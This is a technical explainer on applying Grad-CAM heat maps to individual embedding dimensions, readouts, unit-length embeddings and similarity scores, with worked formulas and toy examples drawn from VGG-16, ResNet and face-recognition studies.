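# Using Grad-CAM to Show Which Image Regions Drive a Single Embedding Dimension

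## How Grad-CAM explains a class score

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for finding the parts of an image on which a neural network's output depends. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, mainly for networks that classify photographs. The user picks a class, and the method produces a coarse heat map, meant to be bright over the regions that raised the network's score for that class. The same computation can start from other numbers inside the network, such as an embedding dimension, which is a single entry in the list of numbers by which the network represents an image. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM this way in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* to see which image regions drive the dimensions of an image classifier.

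A network might give a photograph of a wineglass on a table its highest class score for "wineglass", and the photograph might also have a high value on an embedding dimension that people have labelled "transparent". Different parts of the photograph may well have raised these two values, since a stem is good evidence for a wineglass but poor evidence for transparency. Selvaraju and colleagues built Grad-CAM to show which parts raised the class score. The same method can show which parts raised the "transparent" value if it starts from that dimension instead of the class score.

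### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across this grid. At each position the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. These results are the filter's activations, and they form a new grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters, or channels, and produces one feature map for each. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, so later layers can respond to object parts while early ones respond only to edges and colours. Training sets the filters' weights. Between layers the network usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

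VGG-16, the classifier that Mahner and colleagues studied, is a simple example of the design. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built it and related networks from small 3 × 3 filters and showed that accuracy improved markedly as they increased the depth to 16–19 layers. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which produces 512 feature maps, each a 14 × 14 grid. These maps preserve the photograph's layout, so a high activation in the upper left of a map comes from something in the upper left of the photograph.

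Three fully connected layers follow, in which every number depends on every number in the previous layer, so the layout is lost. The first two layers each produce a list of 4,096 numbers, and the third produces 1,000 class scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The second list of 4,096 is the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. It is an embedding of the image, and images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. "Embedding" can also mean a shorter description that researchers derive from such a list. Mahner and colleagues condensed VGG-16's penultimate layer to 70 dimensions and report finding properties such as "transparent" among them.

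A heat map has to connect the feature maps, which have positions but no classes, to the class scores or the embedding, which have no positions. Grad-CAM does this with gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly and the rest of its layer stayed fixed. These gradients exist because the whole network is one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, as described in the notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of them in one backward pass from the output.

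### Class activation mapping and its restriction

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method that needed no gradients. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that have very little between the last feature maps and the class scores. Such a network reduces each feature map to one number by pooling it over all positions (global average pooling), then multiplies each pooled number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, and wₖ for the weight that connects map k to the chosen class. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum and leave out the constant term, which gives the class score y as

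y = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total. Adding over the channels first, separately at each position, gives

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

and this grid M is the class activation map. Its entries add up to the class score exactly. The value at one position is therefore that position's share of the score, with no approximation anywhere, and enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph shows which regions contributed most.

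The derivation works only if each feature map has a single weight leading to each class. VGG-16 has no such weight because it has two fully connected layers of 4,096 numbers, each followed by a ReLU, between its last feature maps and its scores. A feature map affects the "wineglass" score through all of those numbers. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the fully connected layers from VGG-16 and two other well-known classifiers, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and added a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and one layer of weights. They then trained the modified networks further on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification.

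Rebuilding the network mostly caused only a small loss of accuracy. For the VGG network, the share of validation images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. A worse drawback for anyone studying an existing network is that the map describes the rebuilt network, not the original. The method therefore can't explain an embedding such as the 4,096 numbers of VGG-16's penultimate layer, because rebuilding removes that layer.

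### The Grad-CAM computation

Selvaraju and colleagues left the network unchanged and obtained the missing weights from gradients. First, the program runs the photograph through the network in one forward pass and keeps the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and the score y of the chosen class. They take y before the softmax, because the softmax would turn it into a probability that also depends on the scores of the other classes.

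Next comes a partial backward pass, from y back to the last convolutional layer and no further. It yields one gradient for every position of every feature map, which for VGG-16 means 512 × 196, or about 100,000 numbers. Grad-CAM averages them within each map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score with respect to one activation, Z is the number of positions in the map (196 for a 14 × 14 grid), and αₖ is the channel weight. A positive weight means that adding slightly more of pattern k evenly across the image would raise the wineglass score, and a negative weight means that it would lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature maps. It replaces those layers with one number per channel, valid for small changes around this photograph. The weights differ between photographs, whereas the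 weights wₖ in class activation mapping are the same for every image.

The program then multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

L is the heat map, a grid the same size as the feature maps. The sum inside the brackets, before the ReLU, is the unrectified map.

In a toy example with two channels and four positions, the first channel responds to thin curved edges. The glass is on the right, so this channel's activations are 0 and 4 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. Its gradients are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, which average to a channel weight of 0.5. The second channel responds to woven cloth, with activations of 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Its gradients average to a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum of the two channels is −0.6 and 2 in the top row and −0.2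 and 1 in the bottom row. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the right-hand column, with 2 at the top and 1 at the bottom. The location in the finished map comes entirely from the activations, because averaging the gradients discards their variation across positions.

Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the picture in colour. It enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between neighbouring grid points. VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell of the 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth outlines in a typical Grad-CAM picture come from the interpolation. The program also rescales the values, usually so that the largest gets the brightest colour, which makes brightness relative to the rest of the same map.

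On the kind of network that Zhou and colleagues required, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping produce the same map after rescaling. The gradient of the score is the same at every position of a feature map, and it equals wₖ, or wₖ/Z if one defines the pooling as a mean, as Selvaraju and colleagues do. Rescaling the map removes the constant factor 1/Z. Class activation mapping is therefore the special case of Grad-CAM in which the linearization is exact. In VGG-16, the linearization is approximate.

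Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer, but the choice of layer affects how well the map locates the object. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because it detects the most complex patterns while still preserving where they appear in the image. When they tried earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps located the object progressively worse. They attributed this to the earlier filters covering less of the image and responding only to local detail.

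### Why the negative values go

Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which removes negative values so that the map shows only evidence for the class. This suits a user who wants to know why the network scored "wineglass" highly. More activation at the negative positions would lower that score, and according to Selvaraju and colleagues, those positions probably belong to other classes of object in the picture.

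Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest bright area of each map and comparing it with a box that a person had drawn around the object. The first guess had the wrong class or a badly placed box in 59.65% of the images with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. The test measures how well a map covers the object, which is not quite the same as showing what the network used. For example, taking the absolute value of every gradient before averaging lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but the maps looked somewhat worse. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test hardly penalizes a map that confuses classes.

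The negative part is also useful. Reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the procedure makes the ReLU keep the positions it would otherwise have deleted. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation because it marks the regions whose removal would make the network more confident of the class. The argument for deleting the negative values depends on the image containing rival classes, and an embedding dimension has no rivals in the same sense.

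### Early results

The demonstration that made the method popular uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas earlier techniques that computed gradients back to the pixels gave nearly the same picture for both classes. In a fuller version of the evaluation, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.51% on the box test with VGG-16, compared with 57.20% for class activation mapping on the rebuilt network, and Grad-CAM needed no retraining.

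Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful, meaning bright in the regions the network's computation depends on and nowhere else. In each of 2,510 images, they covered one patch at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the resulting map with Grad-CAM's. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.208 for class activation mapping but still low.

The most practical example in the Grad-CAM paper is a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on new test images, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set by gender, accuracy rose to 90%.

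### Targets other than a class score

The y in the two formulas can be something other than a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues write that it "could be any differentiable activation", and they give the words of a caption and the answer to a question as examples. The target is the number whose gradient Grad-CAM takes, and the user can choose any number that the network computes from the feature maps through differentiable steps.

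The Grad-CAM paper includes examples from a network that writes captions and one that answers questions about pictures. For the captioning network, the target was the log probability of the whole caption. In a picture of a man with a pizza, the map covered the man and the pizza but not the woman beside them, whom the caption left out. The other network was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

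These targets are still similar to a class score, since a network of this kind picks its answer from a fixed list. In *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) observed that the target can in theory be any differentiable activation, but in practice had mostly come from classification. In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the technique could explain activations in any layer of a network, but that they had considered only the output layer.

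Zhou and colleagues had already used a similar approach to explain scores that the original network did not output. They fitted new linear classifiers to the pooled features of one of their rebuilt networks, for scenes and actions that the network had never learned to label, and projected the new weights back onto the feature maps. The highlighted regions tended to be the informative ones there too.

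A dimension of the penultimate layer meets the condition on targets without any fitting, because it lies on the path from the last feature maps to the class scores. The backward pass from the "wineglass" score already goes through it. For the photograph of the glass, switching the target from the class score to a dimension changes the gradients, and therefore the channel weights, but not the feature maps.

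## Replacing the class score with one embedding dimension

Grad-CAM maps an embedding dimension with the same two formulas that it uses for a class. The program puts the dimension's value where the class score stood and computes everything else as before. Write eⱼ for the value of dimension j in a photograph, and Aₖ(p) for the activation of feature map k at position p, where p stands for a row and a column together. The channel weight is then the gradient of eⱼ averaged over the Z positions of feature map k:

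αₖʲ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂eⱼ/∂Aₖ(p)

The unrectified map Mʲ and the heat map Lʲ follow from it:

Mʲ(p) = Σₖ αₖʲ Aₖ(p)

Lʲ(p) = ReLU(Mʲ(p))

An embedding with 70 dimensions gives 70 maps of the same photograph. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) published an early use of this formula in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, targeting one latent dimension at a time.

Only the channel weights change from one dimension to the next, so two dimensions with nearly proportional channel weights get nearly the same Grad-CAM map, even if people would describe the dimensions differently. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) reports something similar for a network that predicts a vehicle's motion from a bird's-eye view of its surroundings. The researchers computed the maps from a single predicted number, the vehicle's x position, because the maps for the other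 parts of the predicted state looked similar.

### Dimensions that the network does not compute

Many of the dimensions that researchers want to map have no differentiable path from the feature maps, unlike the activations in VGG-16's penultimate layer. Mahner and colleagues derived their 70 dimensions from simulated choices, in which VGG-16's activations determined which of three images was the odd one out. This procedure gave every image in the collection a value on each dimension, but it did not produce a function from activations to those values, so there was nothing to differentiate.

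They filled the gap with a readout, a linear function that predicts the dimension from the penultimate layer:

eⱼ ≈ bⱼ + Σₘ Rⱼₘ zₘ

Here zₘ is the m-th of the 4,096 activations in the penultimate layer, Rⱼₘ is its weight for dimension j, and bⱼ is a constant, the bias. Mahner and colleagues fitted the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Once fitted, the readout acts as one more layer on top of the network, and backpropagation goes through it like any other:

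∂eⱼ/∂Aₖ(p) = Σₘ Rⱼₘ ∂zₘ/∂Aₖ(p)

Averaging over positions and adding over channels are both linear operations, so the unrectified map for "transparent" is the sum of 4,096 unrectified maps, one for each number in the penultimate layer, each multiplied by its readout weight. The bias does not contribute because it does not depend on the image.

A map made this way explains the predicted value, which may differ from the value the original procedure assigned. The difference was fairly small for Mahner and colleagues, whose readout explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension and more than 85% in most. Those figures are averages over many images, so the prediction for a particular photograph can still be poor. If the original value is available, it is worth comparing the two before interpreting the map.

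VGG-16 applies a ReLU to its penultimate layer, so many of the 4,096 numbers can be exactly zero for a given photograph. The gradient of such a number is also zero, which makes every channel weight zero and the map blank. Using the value from before the ReLU as the target avoids this. For the same reason, a readout for a non-negative dimension should stay linear when it serves as the target, even though it may sometimes predict a value slightly below zero.

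### The procedure

With these pieces in place, the whole method takes seven steps.

1. Choose a dimension j and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. If the network does not compute the dimension itself, fit a readout on a large set of images for which the dimension's values are known. Fix its weights and attach it to the network.
3. Run the photograph through the network. Keep the feature maps Aₖ of the chosen layer and the value eⱼ.
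4. Decide whether to explain what raised the value or what lowered it. Use eⱼ as the target in the first case and −eⱼ in the second.
5. Backpropagate from the target to the chosen layer, leaving all other dimensions out.
6. Compute the channel weights αₖʲ and the unrectified map, and save that map before changing anything.
7. Apply the ReLU if only positive values matter, enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, and colour it on a scale that suits the comparison.

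For another dimension of the same photograph's embedding, the program goes back to step 4. Each additional dimension requires one partial backward pass and no new forward pass.

The *gradCAM* function in MathWorks' MATLAB already allows this. The user can replace the class with a "reduction function" that turns a layer's output into a single number. The documentation includes an example that returns the layer's 208th entry. Applying this function to the embedding layer instead of the class probabilities makes dimension 208 the target.

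### When the map adds up to the dimension's value

For some networks the unrectified map divides the dimension's value exactly among the positions of the grid. This happens when the dimension is a linear function of globally averaged feature maps:

eⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

As with a class score in such a network, the gradient is the same at every position of feature map k. It equals wⱼₖ/Z, and so does the channel weight αₖʲ. Adding up the unrectified map over all positions gives

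Σₚ Mʲ(p) = Σₚ Σₖ (wⱼₖ/Z) Aₖ(p) = Σₖ wⱼₖ (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = eⱼ − bⱼ

The map thus sums to the dimension's value minus its bias. The bias is not tied to any position, so if it makes up most of the value, the map accounts for only the small remainder. The factor 1/Z makes no difference when the map is rescaled for display, but it is needed for this sum. Without it, the total on a 14 × 14 grid would be 196 times too large.

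*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as families of networks that end in global averaging and one linear layer. Researchers often use the averages as the embedding of such a network. Dimension j is then the average of feature map j, with a weight of one on that map's average and zero on all the others. Its Grad-CAM map is feature map j divided by Z, so the program can skip the backward pass.

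*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) gives a less trivial example. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the averaged features of ResNet-18, a small network of the same family. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations into a new one in which most entries are close to zero, in the hope that each entry will correspond to one recognizable property. Flovik then replaced the class score with one entry at a time and called the method Grad-FAM. His autoencoder is linear, so each entry is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps plus a constant, and the proof above applies.

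A small calculation shows what the sum property does and does not settle. Take two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first has an activation of 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The second has zeros in the top row and 2 in both positions of the bottom row. Each map has an average of 1. Three possible dimensions, all without a bias, weight these averages differently:

| Weights on the two averages | Value of the dimension | Unrectified map, top row | Unrectified map, bottom row | Sum before ReLU | Sum after ReLU |
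|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row of the table, dividing the weights 3 and −1 by the four grid positions gives channel weights of 3/4 and −1/4. The top left corner contributes 3/4 × 4 = 3, and each position in the bottom row of the grid contributes −1/4 × 2 = −0.5. The table's other rows work the same way.

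All three dimensions have the value 2 in this image. The first gets it from the top left corner, partly offset by negative values in the bottom row, while the second gets it entirely from the bottom row. You can't see this difference from the value alone, which is the main reason for drawing the map. For the first dimension, the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the map adds up to 3 instead of 2. The other two maps have no negative values, so the ReLU doesn't change them.

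The table also illustrates a weakness of readouts. Suppose that the two averages were equal in every image used to fit the readout, and that the dimension was always twice their common value. All three sets of weights would then predict the dimension perfectly. Ridge regression would choose weights close to 1 and 1, because its penalty favours small weights spread evenly over correlated inputs. The resulting map would describe that readout accurately, but the map's shape would depend on the choice of penalty. Real activations are rarely identical across thousands of images, but many are correlated, so two readouts that predict a dimension almost equally well can produce noticeably different maps.

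None of this applies to VGG-16. It has fully connected layers above the feature maps, so the Grad-CAM map is not guaranteed to add up to the dimension's value.

### Negative values and the choice of sign

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in the heatmap to zero because those values probably indicate other classes. These classes compete with the target class because a classifier is trained to score the correct class above all the others.

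Embedding dimensions usually don't compete in this way. A wineglass can have high values on both "transparent" and "round", and the bowl of the glass may well raise both. In one of Flovik's examples, the network classified a picture containing a church and a golf ball as a church. The ordinary Grad-CAM map for that class concentrated on the tower. Among the maps for the autoencoder's most active entries, one covered the church, another the golf ball and a third the tower. The golf ball was still represented in the description from which the network computed its class scores, even though the church class scored higher.

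Negative values in a dimension's map therefore mean something different. If the wooden table under the glass has negative values in the map for "transparent", channels active over the table lower the "transparent" value and so partly explain it. The negative values do not imply that the table belongs to a rival dimension. The box test that favoured the ReLU offers little guidance here, because few embedding dimensions have boxes to test against.

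The dimension's own value can also be negative, and both ends of its scale may have a meaning. The MathWorks documentation includes a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. For one digit, it predicts about 27 degrees when the true angle is 29. A rectified map of that output shows the strokes that push the estimate upwards. For a digit with a predicted angle of −27 degrees, the same map would show the strokes that kept the estimate from being even lower, which is unlikely to be what a user wants to know. Reversing the sign of the target makes the map show the strokes that push the estimate downwards instead. The counterfactual explanations of Selvaraju and colleagues use the same arithmetic, but their reversed map shows evidence against a class, while this one shows evidence for rotation in the other direction.

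The sign of some dimensions is arbitrary. Principal component analysis, a common way to condense an embedding, finds directions along which images vary, and either end of a direction can count as positive. Two programs can therefore return the same component with opposite signs. A researcher who applies the ReLU without checking the sign would then get two different heat maps from the same photograph and network, each highlighting regions the other omits.

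One way to handle this is to multiply the target by its own sign, so that the map always shows what pushed the value away from zero. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* mentions another option, which is to replace the ReLU with the absolute value of the weighted sum at each position. The resulting map shows every region that influences the output, but not whether the region raises or lowers it. For the dimension with weights 3 and −1, the map would have 3 in the top left corner and 0.5 in both positions of the bottom row, as if all three positions pushed the output in the same direction. The safest choice is probably to show the unrectified map in two colours, one for positive and one for negative values, with a neutral colour at zero. This keeps the sum property where it holds, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a sign in advance.

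Mahner and colleagues avoided part of the problem by constraining the dimensions to be non-negative, so that they could not cancel each other out and each would describe something present in the image. A higher value on "transparent" means more transparency, so the natural target is the value itself. But the constraint applies only to the dimensions. The readout and the layers below it can have negative weights, so some regions of the photograph can still lower the value.

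### Embeddings scaled to unit length

Many networks divide the embedding by its length before using it, so that only its direction matters. Networks for face recognition, for instance, commonly compare two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The scaled value of dimension j is

êⱼ = eⱼ/‖e‖, where ‖e‖ = √(Σₘ eₘ²)

Its gradient contains the gradients of all the other dimensions:

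∂êⱼ/∂Aₖ(p) = (1/‖e‖) [∂eⱼ/∂Aₖ(p) − êⱼ Σₘ êₘ ∂eₘ/∂Aₖ(p)]

The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the original dimension. The sum in the second term is the gradient of the embedding's length. A region can therefore lower êⱼ without affecting eⱼ at all, simply by making some other dimension larger. Because the unrectified map is linear in the gradients, it changes in the same way:

M̂ʲ = (1/‖e‖) [Mʲ − êⱼ Σₘ êₘ Mᵐ]

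To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the first two dimensions in the table form a whole embedding, with values 2 and 2. Its length is √8, or about 2.83, and both scaled values are about 0.71. The first dimension's map changes from (3, 0) in the top row and (−0.5, −0.5) in the bottom row to (0.53, 0) and (−0.27, −0.27). The second dimension's map changes from (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (−0.53, 0) and (0.27, 0.27). Scaling has reintroduced competition, which the original dimensions did not have, and the two maps are now exact opposites. The top left corner has become strong evidence against the second dimension, even though that dimension gives no weight to the only feature map active there.

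The new maps also sum to zero instead of to the dimension's value, as they do for every scaled dimension in the exact case without biases. Multiplying all the activations by the same factor changes the embedding's length but not its direction, so the scaled values stay the same and the contributions must cancel.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. If later stages of the system receive only the scaled embedding, a region that dilutes a dimension does affect their input. Someone who wants to know where the image looks transparent will find the mixture confusing, and can treat the length as a constant during the backward pass. The map is then Mʲ divided by a fixed number, so after rescaling it looks the same as the map for the original dimension. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) does this to explain similarity scores between faces, and describes earlier work that also kept the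 length out of the gradient. Both options are defensible, but they can produce very different maps, so a study of a scaled embedding should report which one it used.

### What the colours hide

Rescaling each heat map to its own brightest value does little harm when the target is the network's top class, because the user already knows that the class had a high score. But an embedding has dozens or thousands of dimensions, and most photographs have low values on most of them. A program that maps every dimension this way will produce vivid heat maps even for the dimensions with low values.

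For example, if the weights in the table change from 0 and 2 to 0 and 0.02, the value of the dimension falls from 2 to 0.02, and the bottom row of the map falls from 1 to 0.01. After rescaling, the two maps are identical. A dimension with a value of zero can still get a bright map. The weights 1 and −1 give a value of zero and a map with 1 in the top left corner and −0.5 in both positions of the bottom row. The ReLU removes the negative values, and rescaling makes the corner fully bright. The map then looks like clear evidence for a property that the network did not assign to the image.

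The simplest remedy is to print the dimension's value beside its map. To compare one dimension across several photographs, a researcher can use the same colour scale for all of them, with the brightest colour set to the largest value in any map. Comparing different dimensions is harder, since one may range from 0 to 5 over a collection of images and another from 0 to 0.1. It makes sense to divide each map by the typical spread of its dimension first, so that the colours show how large the contributions are relative to that spread.

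Some methods rescale each map and restore the differences in size afterwards. Feature-guided gradient backpropagation, a face recognition method that Zhang and Günther describe, computes a map for each embedding dimension from gradients with respect to the pixels. It normalizes the maps and takes their weighted average. Each dimension's weight is the product of its values for the two faces, minus a threshold. A dimension on which both values are close to zero therefore contributes little, however bright its map was.

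MathWorks recommends a function that rescales the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a dimension represents a property like "outdoors", every part of a landscape might raise the dimension's value. The part that raises it least would then get the same colour as a region with no influence. Dividing the map by its maximum instead avoids this because zero stays at zero.

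### Choosing a layer

The chosen layer must lie between the image and the dimension, and its output must keep a spatial grid. In a standard ResNet, the last such layer has a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, which is much wider than a wineglass stem. VGG-16 has a finer 14 × 14 grid, but even at that size Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps failed to highlight some very thin bicycles, and they suspected that the low resolution was the cause. The problem could be worse for embedding dimensions than for classes, because some dimensions are about thinness, such as one that Mahner and colleagues found in VGG-16 that responds to stringy things.

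Earlier layers have finer grids. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from four successive stages of a network that takes fluid velocity fields as input. Maps from the first stages closely follow fine structures and sharp boundaries in the input, while maps from the last stage distinguish only large areas.

Finer maps are not necessarily more informative. Because a Grad-CAM map takes its locations from the activations, a crisp map from an early layer may mostly show the edges in the photograph and have little connection to the dimension. An early layer is also separated from the target by more non-linear layers, and Grad-CAM approximates their combined effect with one averaged gradient per channel. The sum property is another reason to prefer the last layer, because its proof requires the averaging over positions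 to come directly after the chosen feature maps.

Still, the case for the last layer is weaker for dimensions than for classes. A class score needs the complex patterns that this layer detects, whereas a dimension like "green" may depend on patterns that the network detects much earlier. Liu and colleagues provide one of the few numerical comparisons of layers for maps that start from an embedding. They used the maps to find unusual objects, such as cars and bicycles, in video of a pedestrian walkway, with the sum of all the latent dimensions as the target. They scored the maps by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if every unusual pixel is brighter than every ordinary one and 0.5 for random guessing. The score was 0.89 for the layer with a 50 × 50 grid, 0.92 for 25 × 25 and 0.91 for 12 × 12, the deepest of the three. These differences are small, and finding unusual objects is a different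 task from showing what drives a dimension, but the deepest layer was not clearly the best. A reasonable check is to compute the map at two or three layers and place more trust in regions that appear in all of them.

Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell represents the patch of the photograph directly beneath it, but successive filters widen the area that a cell depends on. In VGG-16, an activation in the last convolutional layer can depend on a square of 196 × 196 pixels, although its cell covers only 16 × 16. To measure which pixels mattered in practice, Zhang and Günther chose one position in the last grid, changed the image in up to 500 small steps to drive the activations there towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed most. In a 101-layer ResNet, some positions depended mainly on a local part of the picture, such as a bear's ear, while others depended on the bear's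 whole body and the background. In deep networks for face recognition, positions at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. So even when the sum property holds, it divides the dimension's value among the grid cells, and a bright cell's activation may depend on pixels some distance away.

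## Heat maps for similarity scores and training losses

Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to an embedding often target one number computed from the whole embedding, such as its similarity to another image's embedding, rather than an individual dimension. This makes sense for networks built to compare images. A face recognition system accepts or rejects a person based on one similarity score, so its users will want an explanation of that score. Using such a number also avoids having to choose a dimension. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that the axes of an embedding do not correspond to quantities the user knows, which leaves no principled way to pick one to explain.

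### Similarity to a reference image

*Tutorial: Concept Activation Maps*, a guide to the pytorch-grad-cam library, uses the averaged features of a 50-layer ResNet as the embedding. The program computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a reference photograph and a new picture, then backpropagates from that score to produce a heat map. When the reference is a photograph of a car, the map covers the car in the new picture. Changing the reference to a photograph of clouds produces a different map of the same picture. According to the tutorial, ImageNet has no "car" or "sky" category, so the network's class scores could not have supplied these targets.

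Such a map answers the question of which parts of a picture make it resemble the reference. It does not tell the user whether the resemblance lies in colour, shape or something else, because it adds up the maps of all the dimensions. To see this, take the dot product as the similarity, with a fixed reference embedding r:

s = Σⱼ rⱼ eⱼ

This has the same form as a readout, so the unrectified maps add up with the same weights:

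Mˢ(p) = Σⱼ rⱼ Mʲ(p)

This holds for any network, including VGG-16, because it follows from the rules of differentiation alone. The map of a single dimension j is the special case where r has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere.

Here are two dimensions on a 2 × 2 grid, with the reference r = (1, 1):

| Target | Value | Unrectified map, top row | Unrectified map, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
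| First dimension | 2 | 3, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Second dimension | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Similarity | 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second dimension supplies a third of the similarity, all of it from the bottom row. Yet the bottom row of the similarity map is blank, because the negative values of the first dimension cancel the positive values of the second. Anyone who saw only this map would conclude that the lower half of the image contributed nothing to the similarity. The maps for the individual dimensions can't be recovered from the similarity map, since many different pairs of maps have the same sum.

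Exact cancellation must be rare in real embeddings, but a dimension's contribution can also be lost among the many others. In *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019) split the similarity scores of 1,000 pairs of face photographs, each pair from the same class, among the 512 dimensions of a face network. On average, the ten largest contributions made up less than 30% of the score.

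### Why cosine similarity gives poor maps

Cosine similarity divides both embeddings by their lengths, which adds a second term to the map, as it does for a single scaled dimension. Write c for the cosine, and r̂ and ê for the two embeddings scaled to unit length. Then

Mᶜ(p) = (1/‖e‖) [Σⱼ r̂ⱼ Mʲ(p) − c Σⱼ êⱼ Mʲ(p)]

The two sums come closer to cancelling as the two images become more alike. When an image is compared with itself, the map is zero everywhere because the cosine is at its maximum, where a small change in any activation has no first-order effect. Plain Grad-CAM on a cosine therefore gives the weakest signal for close matches, which are often the pairs people want explained.

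Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, measured the effect on CUB-200, which has nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with a hand-drawn box around each bird. In a box test like that of Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM located 16.7% of the birds with the cosine as its target and 48.3% with the plain dot product. They attribute the difference to the gradient of the scaling step, which they say takes weight away from the dominant dimensions and scatters the heat. Their own method, which splits the score among positions without averaging gradients, located 50.6%. These figures use the best brightness threshold for each method. At a threshold of 0.2, the dot-product version located only 17.1%.

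### Explaining one pair of images

Stylianou and colleagues had avoided the problem by not differentiating the cosine at all. In a network that ends in average pooling, each embedding dimension is the average of one feature map, so the score splits exactly among the positions of the grid:

c = Σₚ [Σₖ Aₖ(p) rₖ / (Z ‖e‖ ‖r‖)]

The bracketed term is position p's share. It equals the dot-product map with both lengths held constant. Swapping the two images gives the map for the other image. For networks with max pooling, Stylianou and colleagues assign each channel's value to the position where its maximum occurred.

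The heat map here shows how much each region contributed to this particular score, which is a narrower question than with a general reference. In one example, two rooms from different hotels scored as similar, and the maps highlighted matching light fixtures on the headboards. Because the regions' contributions add up to the score, a user can also mark a region, such as a bedspread, and rank other photographs by the similarity that comes from that region alone.

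Separate maps of two photographs don't show which part of one matched which part of the other, so Zhu and colleagues split the score over pairs of positions, one from each image. In a failed search for a person in street photographs, their query region was a pair of shoes, but one of the top results showed no shoes. The paired map connected the shoes to a purse, possibly because both were red. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses a simpler version, which computes the cosine similarity between every position in one image and every position in the other, then draws lines between the 20 most similar pairs. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on how strong the activations are, so the lines show local resemblance, not how much each pair contributes to the overall score.

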